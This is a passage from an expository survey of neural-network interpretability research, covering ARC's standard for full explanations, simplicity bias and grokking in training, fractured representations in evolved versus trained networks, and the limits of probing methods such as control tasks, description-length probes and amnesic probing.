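Shorter proofs also tended to give weaker guarantees. As ARC explains, a proof has to allow for every way the parts of a network might interfere with each other, including interference that hardly matters in practice. If a hundred small errors usually cancel but the proof can't show this, its guarantee has to cover the case where they all add up. Yip and colleagues' guarantees for modular addition were probably loose for a similar reason.

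ARC prefers to assume that there is no hidden pattern until someone points one out. People already reason this way when they guess that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, which nobody has proved. Wu (2024), in *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, applied this approach to the network from *Compact Proofs* by approximating the errors instead of assuming the worst. According to ARC, the results were much closer to the true accuracy than the proven limits were. However, a hidden pattern could make such an estimate badly wrong, while it can't overturn a correct proof.

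### A puzzle solved without a program

In 2023, Stephen Casper set a challenge in which success meant working out a secret rule from a network. He had trained a small transformer to sort pairs of numbers into two classes using the rule, which was a short program built from three inequalities. If each pair is a point on a grid, the rule assigns some regions to one class and the rest to the other.

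Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved the challenge without finding the program. They argued that recovering it was not feasible, because the network seemed to label new points by copying the colours of nearby training points. Casper accepted this but marked the challenge as solved with an asterisk.

Another researcher later argued that the network did have a coherent method. Every row of the grid follows one of six colour patterns, such as all red or blue followed by red. Many units seemed to do simple jobs, like "colour the right-hand part of this row blue", which together produce the patterns. Four hand-picked units out of 1,024 were enough to match the network's answers on 98.7 per cent of the grid. Casper found the case for this structure compelling. He had wanted the earlier solution to explain why the network's mistakes cluster along the curved boundaries between regions, and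 he thought the new analysis came a little closer to doing so.

Both accounts may be partly right. The later researcher suggested that the network might have learned the row patterns as a method but filled in the exact points where the colour changes by imitating nearby examples. Its behaviour would then be a short rule plus many small inaccuracies, and Casper's program would describe only the rule.

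Researchers have continued to use toy networks as exercises. Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles*, for example, has included networks that find the largest number in a list or count its distinct symbols. Such exercises don't necessarily use ARC's standard, so solving one may not fully explain the network by that standard.

### Large random networks can be easier

ARC has had more success with much larger, untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary layered networks with random weights. They used a network's weights to estimate its average output over random inputs without running the network.

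The method calculates each layer's statistics from those of the previous layer. Suppose a unit receives 3x₁ + 4x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are independent and follow the standard bell curve. The sum follows a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5. The average of ReLU over such a curve is its standard deviation divided by √(2π), so the unit's average activation is about 1.99. In later layers the activations are no longer independent or exactly bell-shaped, so the method also tracks how they vary together and, for more precision, more complicated statistics.

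In theory, for high enough precision, this is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the width of the network. In tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it outperformed sampling over a wide range of computation, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. Each of those networks has 327,680 weights, about 760 times as many as the one ARC could not fully explain, so the number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to explain in this sense. Treating weights as typical usually works when they are random, but training arranges them in a way that is far from typical, and a good estimate has to take that arrangement into account.

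In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, Hilton (2026) compares the result to part of the "base case" of a proof by induction. Networks start training with random weights, so ARC hopes to begin with such an estimate and update it as training adds structure. Hilton expects the updating to be much more difficult.

Even random networks get harder to analyse as they get deeper. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, Hilton, Christiano and Wu (2026) offered at least $100,000 in prizes for better estimation methods, starting with networks of eight hidden layers. Phase 1 used 32 layers, and the blogger jamesrahenry reported that clever sampling was still the best approach.

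### Is the standard too strict?

Many researchers would say that an explanation can be useful without predicting how often a network is right. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes their team's move away from trying to reverse-engineer networks as completely as possible. The team now works directly on practical safety problems and judges its methods by whether they help. Nanda had first-hand experience of the more ambitious approach, having led the early work on modular addition.

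In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata is much more optimistic than ARC about understanding networks. He writes that people can now understand most units in models with up to trillions of weights. This doesn't contradict ARC's results, because Cammarata asks whether a person can tell what a unit does and how it relates to other units. ARC could do that for five units in its 432-weight network and still count the network as unexplained.

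ARC argues that fully understanding its small networks is practically a prerequisite for fully understanding large language models, which can easily do the same tasks. This is plausible for full understanding by ARC's standard, but less so for legibility in general. A network with only 16 units has little room to give each feature its own unit, and the hand-built design with separate features needed 22. Larger networks have more room, so parts of them may be easier to read even if nobody can explain the whole network.

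ARC's standard is also lenient in that it doesn't require anyone to understand the explanation. ARC expects that an explanation of a large network could be as long and as incomprehensible to people as the network itself, and that an algorithm would read it instead. The work on random networks already gives accurate estimates without identifying any feature a person would recognise. Whether a network passes ARC's test therefore doesn't show whether people can understand it.

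The best argument for the standard is that it shows how much an explanation leaves out. An account of five units can be correct without explaining what the other 11 do. A formula that fits 99 per cent of the variation may miss the rare cases that matter most for safety. Somebody who wants to rule out rare failures needs an explanation that predicts the error rate, not just a description of how the network usually works.

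The standard for a full explanation covers both how the network finds the right answer and which mistakes it makes, but these are better considered separately when asking whether simple behaviour has a simple mechanism. The 432-weight network was trained to find the second-largest number in a list, but it gets nearly one list in twenty wrong, and nobody has a short description of which lists those are. Keane's experiment suggests that the mistakes come from interference by the eight numbers that don't matter to the correct answer, since the network made none when he set them to zero. A fairly short account of how it finds the right answer may therefore exist, even if predicting its mistakes requires most of the 432 weights.

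## Does training favour simple internal structure, or only simple behaviour?

Training produced the tangled connections in ARC's 432-weight network, using a loss that doesn't directly reward simple internal structure. There is good evidence that the usual network designs and training methods favour simple behaviour. The evidence on whether they also favour simple internal structure is more mixed, and some of it suggests they don't.

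### Why simple functions are common

Suppose somebody sets all of a network's weights at random, records which function it computes, and repeats this many times. The probability P(f) of a function f is the share of random settings that produce it. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis argued that complicated functions are always rare. They proposed an upper limit of roughly

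P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) − b),

where K(f) is an estimate of the function's description length, and a and b are constants that depend on the network's design but not on f.

An argument from data compression shows why such a limit should exist. Anyone who knows the network's design can, in principle, work out P(f) for every function, then give common functions short labels and rare ones long labels, as Morse code does with letters. The best labels take about log₂(1/P(f)) bits, so a function that appears in 1 in 1,024 random networks gets a 10-bit label. The label and a description of the design together identify the function, so the function's description length is at most their combined length. A function with no short description must therefore be rare.

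With seven true-or-false inputs, for example, a function is a list of 128 answers, and there are 2¹²⁸ possible lists. Most of them have no description much shorter than 128 bits, so a random network has almost no chance of computing any particular one of these. A function with a 20-bit description could come up as often as once in a million networks, ignoring constants. Valle-Pérez and his co-authors sampled small networks with seven inputs and found that the most common functions were highly compressible.

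The argument assumes that the network's design has a short description, since otherwise the limit is too loose to matter. Tests of the limit use a compression program to estimate description length. The limit is only an upper bound, so a simple function can still be rare. For example, checking whether an odd number of inputs are true is a simple function, but ordinary layered networks hardly ever compute it by chance.

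Findings about networks with random weights may not apply to trained networks. Mingard, Rees and colleagues addressed this in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025). They accurately predicted which functions gradient descent finds on small true-or-false tasks by combining each function's probability under random weights with how well it fits the training data. They could weaken the preference for simple functions by changing the scale of the random weights, so the preference depends partly on that scale.

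All of this concerns which function a network computes, not how it computes it. P(f) adds up the probabilities of all the weight settings that give f, regardless of their internal structure. The two-unit network for the larger-number task computes the same function at every angle of rotation, and if the random weights follow a bell curve, all angles are equally likely. But each unit holds h₁ or h₂ on its own only at multiples of 90 degrees, so chance alone would almost always produce a network whose units mix the two.

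### The cost of memorising

Weight decay, a common addition to the loss, penalises the weights themselves in proportion to the sum of their squares, so if two networks have the same outputs, the one with smaller weights has the lower total loss. Varma, Shah and colleagues used this in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) to explain why networks that have memorised their examples later switch to a general method, such as the circles in modular addition.

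"Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency" (Varma et al., 2023) argues that training builds both a memorising circuit and a general one. The memorising circuit develops quickly, but it needs larger weights as examples are added because it has to store each answer. The general circuit develops slowly, but the weights it needs don't grow with the number of examples. Weight decay penalises large weights, so it favours whichever circuit needs smaller ones. Suppose that memorising adds 0.1 to the sum of squared weights for each example, while the general circuit adds 200 in total. The two are equal at 2,000 examples. With 1,000 examples, memorising adds only 100, so weight decay favours it. With 3,000 it adds 300, so training gradually shifts to the general circuit.

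This led Varma and colleagues to predict that a network could also switch back to memorising. They took networks that had already learned the general method and trained them further on fewer examples than the break-even number. As predicted, the networks switched back and began to fail on new questions.

Weight decay can't be the whole explanation, though. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, cite experiments in which grokking happened without it, and even while the weights were growing overall. In one of their own runs, which did use weight decay, a transformer learned its training examples of division modulo 97 in under 1,000 steps but needed about 79,000 to solve the rest. Regular patterns formed gradually in its units, although its accuracy on new questions stayed near zero for tens of thousands of steps.

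A solution with a small weight-decay penalty is also not necessarily readable. In the two-unit network, the squared output weights add up to 1² + 1² = 2. After the rotation, the weights are 1.4 and 0.2, and 1.4² + 0.2² is also 2. Weight decay therefore can't favour the readable version of a general method over a rotated one, although it can favour that method over a memorised table.

### States that merge

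The best example of training that produces a simple internal procedure comes from recurrent networks. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025), van Rossem and Saxe trained a 100-unit network to read a string of binary digits and output 1 if it contained an odd number of ones. The network trained only on strings of up to ten digits, but it also gave correct answers for strings of 10,000 digits.

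The loss did not reward correct answers on long strings, but a simple procedure would explain them. It only has to track whether the number of ones so far is odd or even, switching on every 1 and staying the same on every 0. For 1011, the result after each digit is odd, odd, even and odd, so the answer is "odd". This procedure is a finite automaton, a fixed set of states with a rule for which state follows each input.

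To check whether the network had learned such an automaton, van Rossem and Saxe treated each distinct vector of hidden activations as a state and recorded which state followed each digit. They repeated this throughout training. At first the number of states grew until every training string had its own, forming a tree in which each path spells out a string. A complete tree for strings of up to ten digits has 2,047 states, including the starting state. Then, as the training loss reached zero, states began to merge. Once every digit led back to an existing state, accuracy jumped for strings of all lengths at the same time.

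Their explanation is that merging is sometimes the fastest way to reduce the error. Suppose two strings have similar activations and need the same output, but the network gets only the first one right. Similar activations produce similar outputs, so moving the second string's activations towards the first's improves the second's output. According to the theory, two states can merge only if they need the same output after every possible continuation. All 103,460 pairs that merged met this condition.

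For two strings to merge, the theory also requires N · G^(n − m) to exceed some constant, where N is the number of continuations in the training data, m is the length of the shorter string, and n is the length of the shortest continuation (zero here). G is the fraction of the distance between activations that remains after each step at the start of training, and smaller starting weights make it smaller. If G is 0.5, then G^(n − m) is 4 for two-digit strings and 1,024 for ten-digit ones, so long strings merge more easily than short ones. If G is 0.9, it is only about 2.9 for ten-digit strings. Experiments confirmed that merging needs small starting weights and enough data. Without them, the network fitted its training strings but did no better than guessing on long ones.

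The final automaton still had far more than the two states it needed, and a standard algorithm for removing redundant states reduced it to two. The redundant states don't affect any output, so nothing in the loss would remove them.

Van Rossem and Saxe got similar results on tasks defined by random automata. The results were less clear in a transformer trained on modular subtraction, where merging appeared in the attention patterns but not in the hidden layer. The theory leaves out weight decay and noise, so gradient descent can apparently simplify a network's states without either.

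### Easy and hard pictures

If easy tasks lead to simpler internal structure, networks trained on easy and hard tasks should differ. Jankowski, Radicchi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks*, using networks with one hidden layer of 64 units that tell two handwritten digits apart. The easy pair was 0 and 7, which look the least alike, and the hard pair was 7 and 9, which look the most alike. After training, the researchers replaced every weight with its sign, +1 or −1. The networks for the easy pair remained fairly accurate, while those for the hard pair fell to chance.

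This suggests that the easy task needs less precise weights, and so a shorter description of them. But the description is still long, and the lower precision hardly makes it easier to follow. Each image has 784 pixels, so the signs of the connections from the pixels to the 64 hidden units alone take 784 × 64 = 50,176 bits.

Much of the collapse on the hard task probably came from turning many tiny weights into full-sized ones. When Jankowski and colleagues removed enough of the smallest weights before reducing the rest to signs, accuracy on the hard pair rose sharply. At some levels of pruning, the signs even gave higher accuracy than the exact weights. The signs of the larger weights were therefore enough for the hard task too.

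Jankowski and colleagues define a task's complexity by how much accuracy a network loses under such changes, so complex tasks lead to fragile networks by definition. There is suggestive independent evidence in how closely the accuracy loss matches the visual similarity of the digits. For example, networks that distinguish 0 from 3 lost very little accuracy, while those that distinguish 1 from 7 fell to about 50 per cent.

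### One output, many hidden layers

Networks without activation functions show how little the outputs determine about the inside. Two such layers compute W₂W₁x. For any grid of numbers A that has an inverse,

W₂W₁ = (W₂A⁻¹)(AW₁).

A network with first-layer weights AW₁ and second-layer weights W₂A⁻¹ gives the same outputs as the original. For example, the original network might multiply its first input by 4 and leave its second unchanged. If A adds the second hidden unit to the first, its rows are (1, 1) and (0, 1), and the rows of its inverse are (1, −1) and (0, 1).

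| | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Rows of the first-layer weights | (2, 0) and (0, 1) | (2, 1) and (0, 1) |
| Rows of the second-layer weights | (2, 0) and (0, 1) | (2, −2) and (0, 1) |
| Hidden layer for the input (3, 5) | (6, 5) | (11, 5) |
| Output for the input (3, 5) | (12, 5) | (12, 5) |
| Hidden layer for the input (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Hidden layer for the input (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
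| Sum of the squared weights | 10 | 15 |

The rewritten network's first hidden unit mixes the two inputs, and the second layer subtracts the unwanted part. Even the similarities between inputs have changed. The hidden vectors for (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles in the original network but only 45 degrees apart in the rewritten one.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out every possible solution for networks with two such layers. They found that the outputs put almost no constraint on the hidden activations. They could arrange the hidden activations for a set of items in the shape of an elephant without changing any output. They also altered a ReLU network that recognises handwritten digits so that its activations for 1,024 images together looked like a picture of two elephants, and it still assigned every training image to the same digit as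 before.

They then asked whether noise would favour some of these solutions over others. Noise in the inputs does not favour any of them, because the resulting error depends only on the product W₂W₁, so it is the same for both networks in the table. But if we add equal noise to every weight and test the two networks on the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), the extra error is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, apart from a term that is the same for both. This makes the extra error 50 per cent larger for the rewritten network.

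Braun, Grant and Saxe proved that the solutions most resistant to noise in the weights all represent inputs with the same pattern of similarities, which the training data determines. Solutions that perform well on new data need not share such a pattern. Their experiments with ReLU networks gave similar results. Adding useless units or rescaling existing ones made a network more sensitive to noise in its weights. Duplicating units did less harm, because the noise in the copies partly averages out.

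This is a reason to expect order, and it may help explain why networks trained on the same task often develop similar representations. But it doesn't make individual units interpretable. Rotating the hidden layer of a linear network leaves all the similarities and the sum of the squared weights unchanged, so even the most robust solution can have units with no obvious meaning. The proofs also cover only which solutions exist, so they don't show which ones training reaches.

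### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) proposes that ordinary training produces disordered internal representations without anyone intending it. The paper calls this the fractured entangled representation hypothesis. A representation is fractured if the network uses several separate mechanisms for something that one could do. It is entangled if mechanisms that should be independent interfere with each other.

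Two networks can produce the same symmetrical drawing with different internal structures. Suppose the brightness at position x should be 3 times the distance from the centre line. One network computes |x| and multiplies it by 3. Another has separate units for the left and right halves, each with its own weight of 3. Both give a brightness of 6 at x = −2 and x = 2. If we change one weight from 3 to 4, the first network gives 8 at both positions and the drawing stays symmetrical, while the second gives 8 at one and 6 at the other.

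The study used networks from Picbreeder, a website that opened in 2008 and let visitors breed pictures. A small network drew each picture by computing every pixel's hue, saturation and brightness from its coordinates and its distance from the centre. Visitors saw 15 pictures at a time and chose the ones they liked. The site then made the next 15 by randomly changing the networks that drew the chosen pictures, sometimes adding new units or connections. Nobody set a target, and visitors could continue from one another's pictures.

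Kumar and colleagues took a network that generates a picture of a skull and converted it into an ordinary layered network that did exactly the same calculations. They then used gradient descent to train a second network of the same shape, starting from random weights, to reproduce the skull pixel by pixel. The two networks' pictures looked the same. Each network's input is a position in the picture, so a unit's activations across all positions also form a picture, which let the researchers show everything each unit did.

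In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and remained to the end. The network used only 24 distinct internal pictures, and different units handled the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained network, the pictures were a patchwork of irregular, finely detailed patterns, and their left and right sides did not match until the output layer.

They also varied one weight at a time and redrew the skull. In the evolved network, changing some weights opened the mouth or made one eye wink. In a network that drew an apple, changing a single weight swung the stem from side to side. In the trained networks, changing a weight usually distorted the picture and broke its symmetry.

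*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the general problem, which is that two representations can agree on all the observed data but respond differently to interventions. The two linear networks in the table are a small example. For the input (3, 5), doubling the first hidden unit changes the output to (24, 5) in the original network and (34, 5) in the rewritten one.

Kumar and colleagues stress that an orderly internal structure is not the same as a short description. The most compressed network for drawing a skull, for instance, might have no separate control for the mouth. They suspect that the orderly structure depended on the sequence in which features appeared. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry came first, then something like a face, and then a skull, so each feature could build on the previous ones. Gradient descent was instead trained on the finished picture from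 the start. The fixed target may matter more than the method, because an earlier experiment that evolved networks towards set images, without people choosing, also produced bloated networks.

### How much the skull proves

The difference between the networks is probably real, rather than a result of looking at the trained network in the wrong rotation. Kumar and colleagues tried one natural rotation, based on the directions in which each layer's activations vary most, and it made the pictures only slightly more orderly. They also changed weights in random directions, a test that doesn't depend on finding the right rotation, and the trained network's skull image still lost its shape. Networks with only ReLU units showed the same disorder.

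The difference is less clearly one of legibility. The look-up table for the larger-number task is easy to understand, but it is badly fractured by the standard of the weight sweeps, because changing one of its outgoing weights spoils a single answer and breaks the overall pattern. The sweeps measure how a network behaves when its weights change, which matters for further learning, but a readable network can still do badly on them.

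The choice of pictures also favours the evolved networks. The skull is whatever the evolved network happened to draw, so a neat way of drawing it had to exist, which isn't true of most pictures. Kumar and colleagues studied three pictures, while the Picbreeder records they drew on contain 9,758. The people who bred the pictures may have preferred symmetry. The trained network saw only one skull, so training didn't reward it for learning anything about skulls in general. Kumar and colleagues accept that training on many skulls might produce a more unified network, and leave this for later work. Since every pixel was in the training data, the comparison can't show that disorder makes a network worse on new inputs.

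They generalise from the picture to everything a large language model knows, which is a big extrapolation. In one of their examples, GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but not chickens, ducks and geese, while GPT-4 gets both right. They concede that GPT-4 might have learned a single method for adding or might just have separate methods that cover more cases, and that its answers alone aren't enough to tell which.

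### Changing the recipe

Later experiments suggest that gradient descent doesn't have to produce such disorder. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the wiring of an evolved network but replaced its weights with random ones and retrained it. With suitable settings, the network developed partly ordered units, many of them symmetrical. They also removed units that closely resembled others in the same layer, retraining after each round. This reduced one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and left clearer, more symmetrical patterns. Removing the same number of weights by other methods didn't have this effect, so which connections remain seems to matter, not just how many.

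Depth also mattered. Do and colleagues added or removed up to three layers, then changed each network's weights one at a time and asked an AI model whether the result still looked like a skull. They scored each network by the share of weights that passed this test. The score peaked at a particular depth for each picture and fell quickly at greater or smaller depths. It is a rough guide, though, because a weight that hardly affects the picture passes the test however disordered the network is.

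Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026), in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, rebuilt Picbreeder with AI agents in place of the human visitors. The agents looked at the pictures and chose which to breed, again without a target. According to Sakana AI's *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* (2026), a skull that the agents evolved changed smoothly under small alterations and was less fractured than one from gradient descent, but its features were less cleanly separated than those of the skull that people had bred. This is only one more skull, but it suggests that at least some of the order can arise without human taste.

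The most direct test is the one by Sheppard and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the original skull study. They trained a second network alongside the main one to compress each unit's activation picture to just two numbers and then rebuild it. Irregular pictures are hard to rebuild from so little, so the researchers added the rebuilding error to the main network's loss:

total loss = error on the task + λ × rebuilding error.

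The number λ sets the weight given to regularity. With this addition, gradient descent produced a butterfly whose internal pictures were visibly more regular than those from ordinary training.

They also tested versions of the method on division modulo 97. With weight decay, the best version cut the typical number of training steps before grokking by a factor of about 12. Without weight decay, it could cut the number more than a hundredfold compared with ordinary training. These figures include only the main network's steps, not the work of training the second network. Regular units evidently helped the network find the general solution sooner, but the researchers had added a reward for regularity to the loss.

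## What does a successful probe show about how a network works?

Kumar and colleagues could draw everything each unit in their skull networks did, but nobody can inspect a unit's responses to every sentence a language model might receive. So researchers often choose a feature and train a probe to predict it from the activations. A successful probe does not show whether the network uses the information, or whether the rest of the representation is as simple as the part the probe found.

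### How a probing study works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model represents parts of speech. They start with sentences in which people have labelled every word as a noun, a verb and so on. They run the model on these sentences and record the vector of activations for each word at one layer. Then they train the probe on most of these vectors, leaving the model unchanged, and measure the probe's accuracy on vectors from sentences they set aside.

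A linear probe computes one weighted sum of the activations for each possible label and picks the label with the highest result. A nonlinear probe is usually a small network with its own layer of ReLUs.

A probe's accuracy means little without a comparison. If 60 per cent of the words in a text are not nouns, a probe can be right 60 per cent of the time by always answering "not a noun". Many studies also train the same probe on an untrained copy of the network, because even random weights preserve a lot of information about the input.

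### A feature that no linear probe can read

Exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two things is true, is the standard example of information that a layer can contain but a linear probe cannot extract. Suppose a layer has two units, x and y, each either 0 or 1. The four possible activation vectors are the corners of a square. Exclusive-or is true at (0, 1) and (1, 0), which are diagonally opposite, so no straight line separates them from the other two corners.

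A linear probe answers "true" when w₁x + w₂y + b is above zero. To get both true corners right, it needs w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0, which add up to

w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0.

To get both false corners right, it needs b ≤ 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0, which add up to

w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0.

These conditions contradict each other, so the probe always gets at least one corner wrong. For example, the rule x + y − 0.5 > 0 fails only at (1, 1).

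A nonlinear probe can compute exclusive-or correctly for all four inputs with ReLU(x + y) − 2 · ReLU(x + y − 1). A linear probe would also succeed if the layer had a third unit for the product xy, because exclusive-or equals x + y − 2xy. A linear probe's failure therefore doesn't show that the information is missing. But the nonlinear probe's success is also hard to interpret, because the probe may compute exclusive-or itself even if the network never does.

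### Did the probe do the work?

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn by itself. They studied ELMo, a language model whose vector for each word depends on the rest of the sentence. They trained probes to predict 45 part-of-speech labels, and also trained probes on a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary has a random label that stays the same in every sentence. "Walk" might always be labelled an adjective. ELMo can't have represented these labels because they are random, so a probe can only succeed by memorising words. They defined selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the part-of-speech task minus its accuracy on the control task.

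| Probe | Parts of speech (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The largest probe was hardly better than the linear one at the real task but far better at memorising, so its success is weaker evidence about ELMo. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's slightly higher accuracy may only mean that words are easier to identify there.

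Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the idea behind control tasks. They argued that, as far as information is concerned, there is no difference between a probe learning a task and a representation encoding it. They measured the information that activations R carry about a label T as

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R),

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the label beforehand and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once one has the activations. If the four corners of the square are equally likely, the exclusive-or starts with 1 bit of uncertainty, and x and y together remove all of it. A weak probe would underestimate this, so Pimentel and colleagues recommended using whichever probe predicts best, however complicated it is.

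One argument undermines much of probing. A network computes its activations from the sentence, and no amount of processing can add information about the sentence's grammar. If different sentences always give different activations, no information is lost either, so the activations contain exactly as much information as the sentence. Likewise, the pixels of a photograph already contain all the information about whether it shows a dog. We would therefore learn only about the language from a perfect probe, and nothing about the network.

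A network can change how easy information is to extract. Pimentel and colleagues called for a rigorous measure of this but didn't offer one. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) later defined information relative to an observer with limited data. By that definition, processing can increase information, because it can make a label easier to learn.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, had already proposed a practical score. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. As in surprise accounting, a label takes log₂(1/p) bits to send if the probe gave it a probability of p, so confident, correct predictions mean fewer bits. Bob doesn't have Alice's probe, so she sends a small batch of labels without one. Both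 then train the same probe on that batch and use it for the next, larger batch, and so on. The score is the total number of bits sent, which stays small if the probe needs only a few examples to learn the feature.

On ELMo's first layer, a probe with two hidden layers was 97.5 per cent accurate on the real labels and 91.9 per cent on the random ones. The two sets differed much more in description length, the number of bits needed to send the labels. With the probe, the real labels took 96 kilobits and the random ones 515, while either set would take about 5,100 without one. Description length also stayed stable when Voita and Titov changed the probe's size, unlike accuracy. It seems the better measure of how easily a feature can be read out, since it covers nonlinear features without rewarding memorisation.

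### Did the network use the information?

A probe can perfectly predict something a network never uses, as with prime sums in the look-up table. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested for this in BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. They trained a linear probe, deleted the directions it used, trained another on what was left, and repeated this until no linear probe beat guessing the most common label. Then they checked whether BERT could still predict words, which it had done with about 94 per cent accuracy before the deletions.

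| Feature | Probe accuracy (%) | Word prediction after deleting the feature (%) | Word prediction after deleting equally many random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Whether a phrase starts here | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

BERT evidently relied on parts of speech. A probe could also easily detect where phrases start, but deleting that information did not hurt BERT's performance. Across the six features Elazar and colleagues tested, the probe's accuracy did not predict how much a feature mattered. They deleted the features from BERT's last layer, so earlier layers may already have used phrase boundaries.

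To test whether a network relies on a feature, researchers still often delete only the direction their probe found. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, shows why that doesn't work. Suppose a layer stores a feature y twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads only the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves (0, y), and a new probe can still read y perfectly from the second. If the rest of the network reads the first copy, its performance collapses, and if it reads the second, nothing changes. Neither result shows whether the network relies on y, because the layer still contains y.

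Jiang deleted the direction a probe had found in small networks that tracked things like nested brackets or whether the number of ones so far was odd. A new probe then recovered the original accuracy in almost every case, and in one network accuracy went from 0.987 to 0.988. When he applied repeated deletion to two pretrained models, they lost 71 and 89 per cent of their accuracy, while random deletions of the same size reduced it by less than 3 per cent. Features that had seemed irrelevant were therefore essential. Even repeated deletion removes only what a linear probe can find, so it can leave nonlinear traces such as an exclusive-or.

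### Probing in 2025 and 2026

Control tasks remain in use. Barez and colleagues present selectivity as a baseline for probes, and *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies random word labels much as Hewitt and Liang did. Other work adapts the idea to test for different shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning will work when researchers patch them in elsewhere. Activations from early steps work more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising how early a step is. To control for this, the researchers shuffled the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 main probes outperformed their controls.

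A linear probe can succeed even on a network that has learned nothing. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) describes a simulation that scrambles two hidden coordinates and passes the result to a network. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe could recover the original coordinates almost perfectly, even if the network's weights were random. The probe succeeds because each unit computes a different nonlinear mixture of the inputs, and with so many mixtures, some weighted sum of them comes close to almost any smooth function.

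Kutluozen and colleagues therefore recommend also predicting the activations from the features. They tested the image network DINOv3 on drawn scenes with four people and two animals. Linear probes accounted for 88 per cent of the variation in the figures' positions, but the positions accounted for only 18 per cent of the variation in the activations, compared with 2 per cent in untrained copies. Training had made the positions much more prominent, though most of the variation in the layer came from something else. In larger versions of DINOv3, the positions were easier to read but accounted for a smaller share of the variation in the activations.

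A low reverse score rules out describing the whole layer as a map of positions, even when a probe scores 88 per cent. The low score isn't a defect in itself, since an image network has more to represent than twelve coordinates. Reverse scores can also show effects of training that ordinary probes miss. In the simulation, training with weight decay raised the reverse score from 0.78 to 0.99, while the ordinary probe's score was 1.00 with or without it.

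### Easy features take up more room

A network's activations can look much simpler than its computation. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a four-layer network on lists of 32 binary digits to give two separate answers. The easy one was the value of a particular digit. The hard one was whether four other digits contained an odd number of ones:

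easy = A

hard = (W + X + Y + Z) mod 2.

The network learned both features perfectly, including on new lists. A later paper, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), reports that the easy feature accounts for over 50 per cent of the variation in the network's last hidden layer and the hard one for about 5 per cent, even though the output layer reads both directly from that layer.

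Suppose a layer stores an easy feature as +3 or −3 in one direction and a hard feature as +1 or −1 in another. A linear probe can read both perfectly, even though the easy feature makes up 90 per cent of the total variance. Variance depends on the square of the size, so it is 9 for the easy feature and 1 for the hard one.

Many common methods treat variation as a sign of importance. Principal component analysis, for example, finds the directions in which activations vary most, and researchers often plot the top two. When Lampinen and colleagues did this, the points formed two clean clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, with no visible sign of the hard feature. Someone who saw only the plot would conclude that the network did something very simple. Keeping only those two components was enough for the network to get every easy answer right, but its accuracy on the hard feature stayed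 at chance until the researchers kept at least four.

Training order explains part of the bias, because networks learn easy features sooner, and this makes those features more prominent. Training the network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap, though the easy feature still dominated. Another part of the bias arises because a network can compute a hard feature in several ways. It can compute exclusive-or as "x or y, but not both" or as "x without y, or y without x", and each method leaves different intermediate results in the activations. A measurement of only the final answer misses these intermediate results. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on the hard feature first and also counted every pattern in that feature's four digits, the gap disappeared.

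Similar biases appeared in transformers and image networks, and features that were rare in the training data were also less prominent than common ones. However, some image networks represented shape more strongly than colour, even though colour was easier to learn, and one combination of training settings slightly favoured hard features. All of these networks were small and trained on artificial tasks, so the size of the bias in large models is uncertain.

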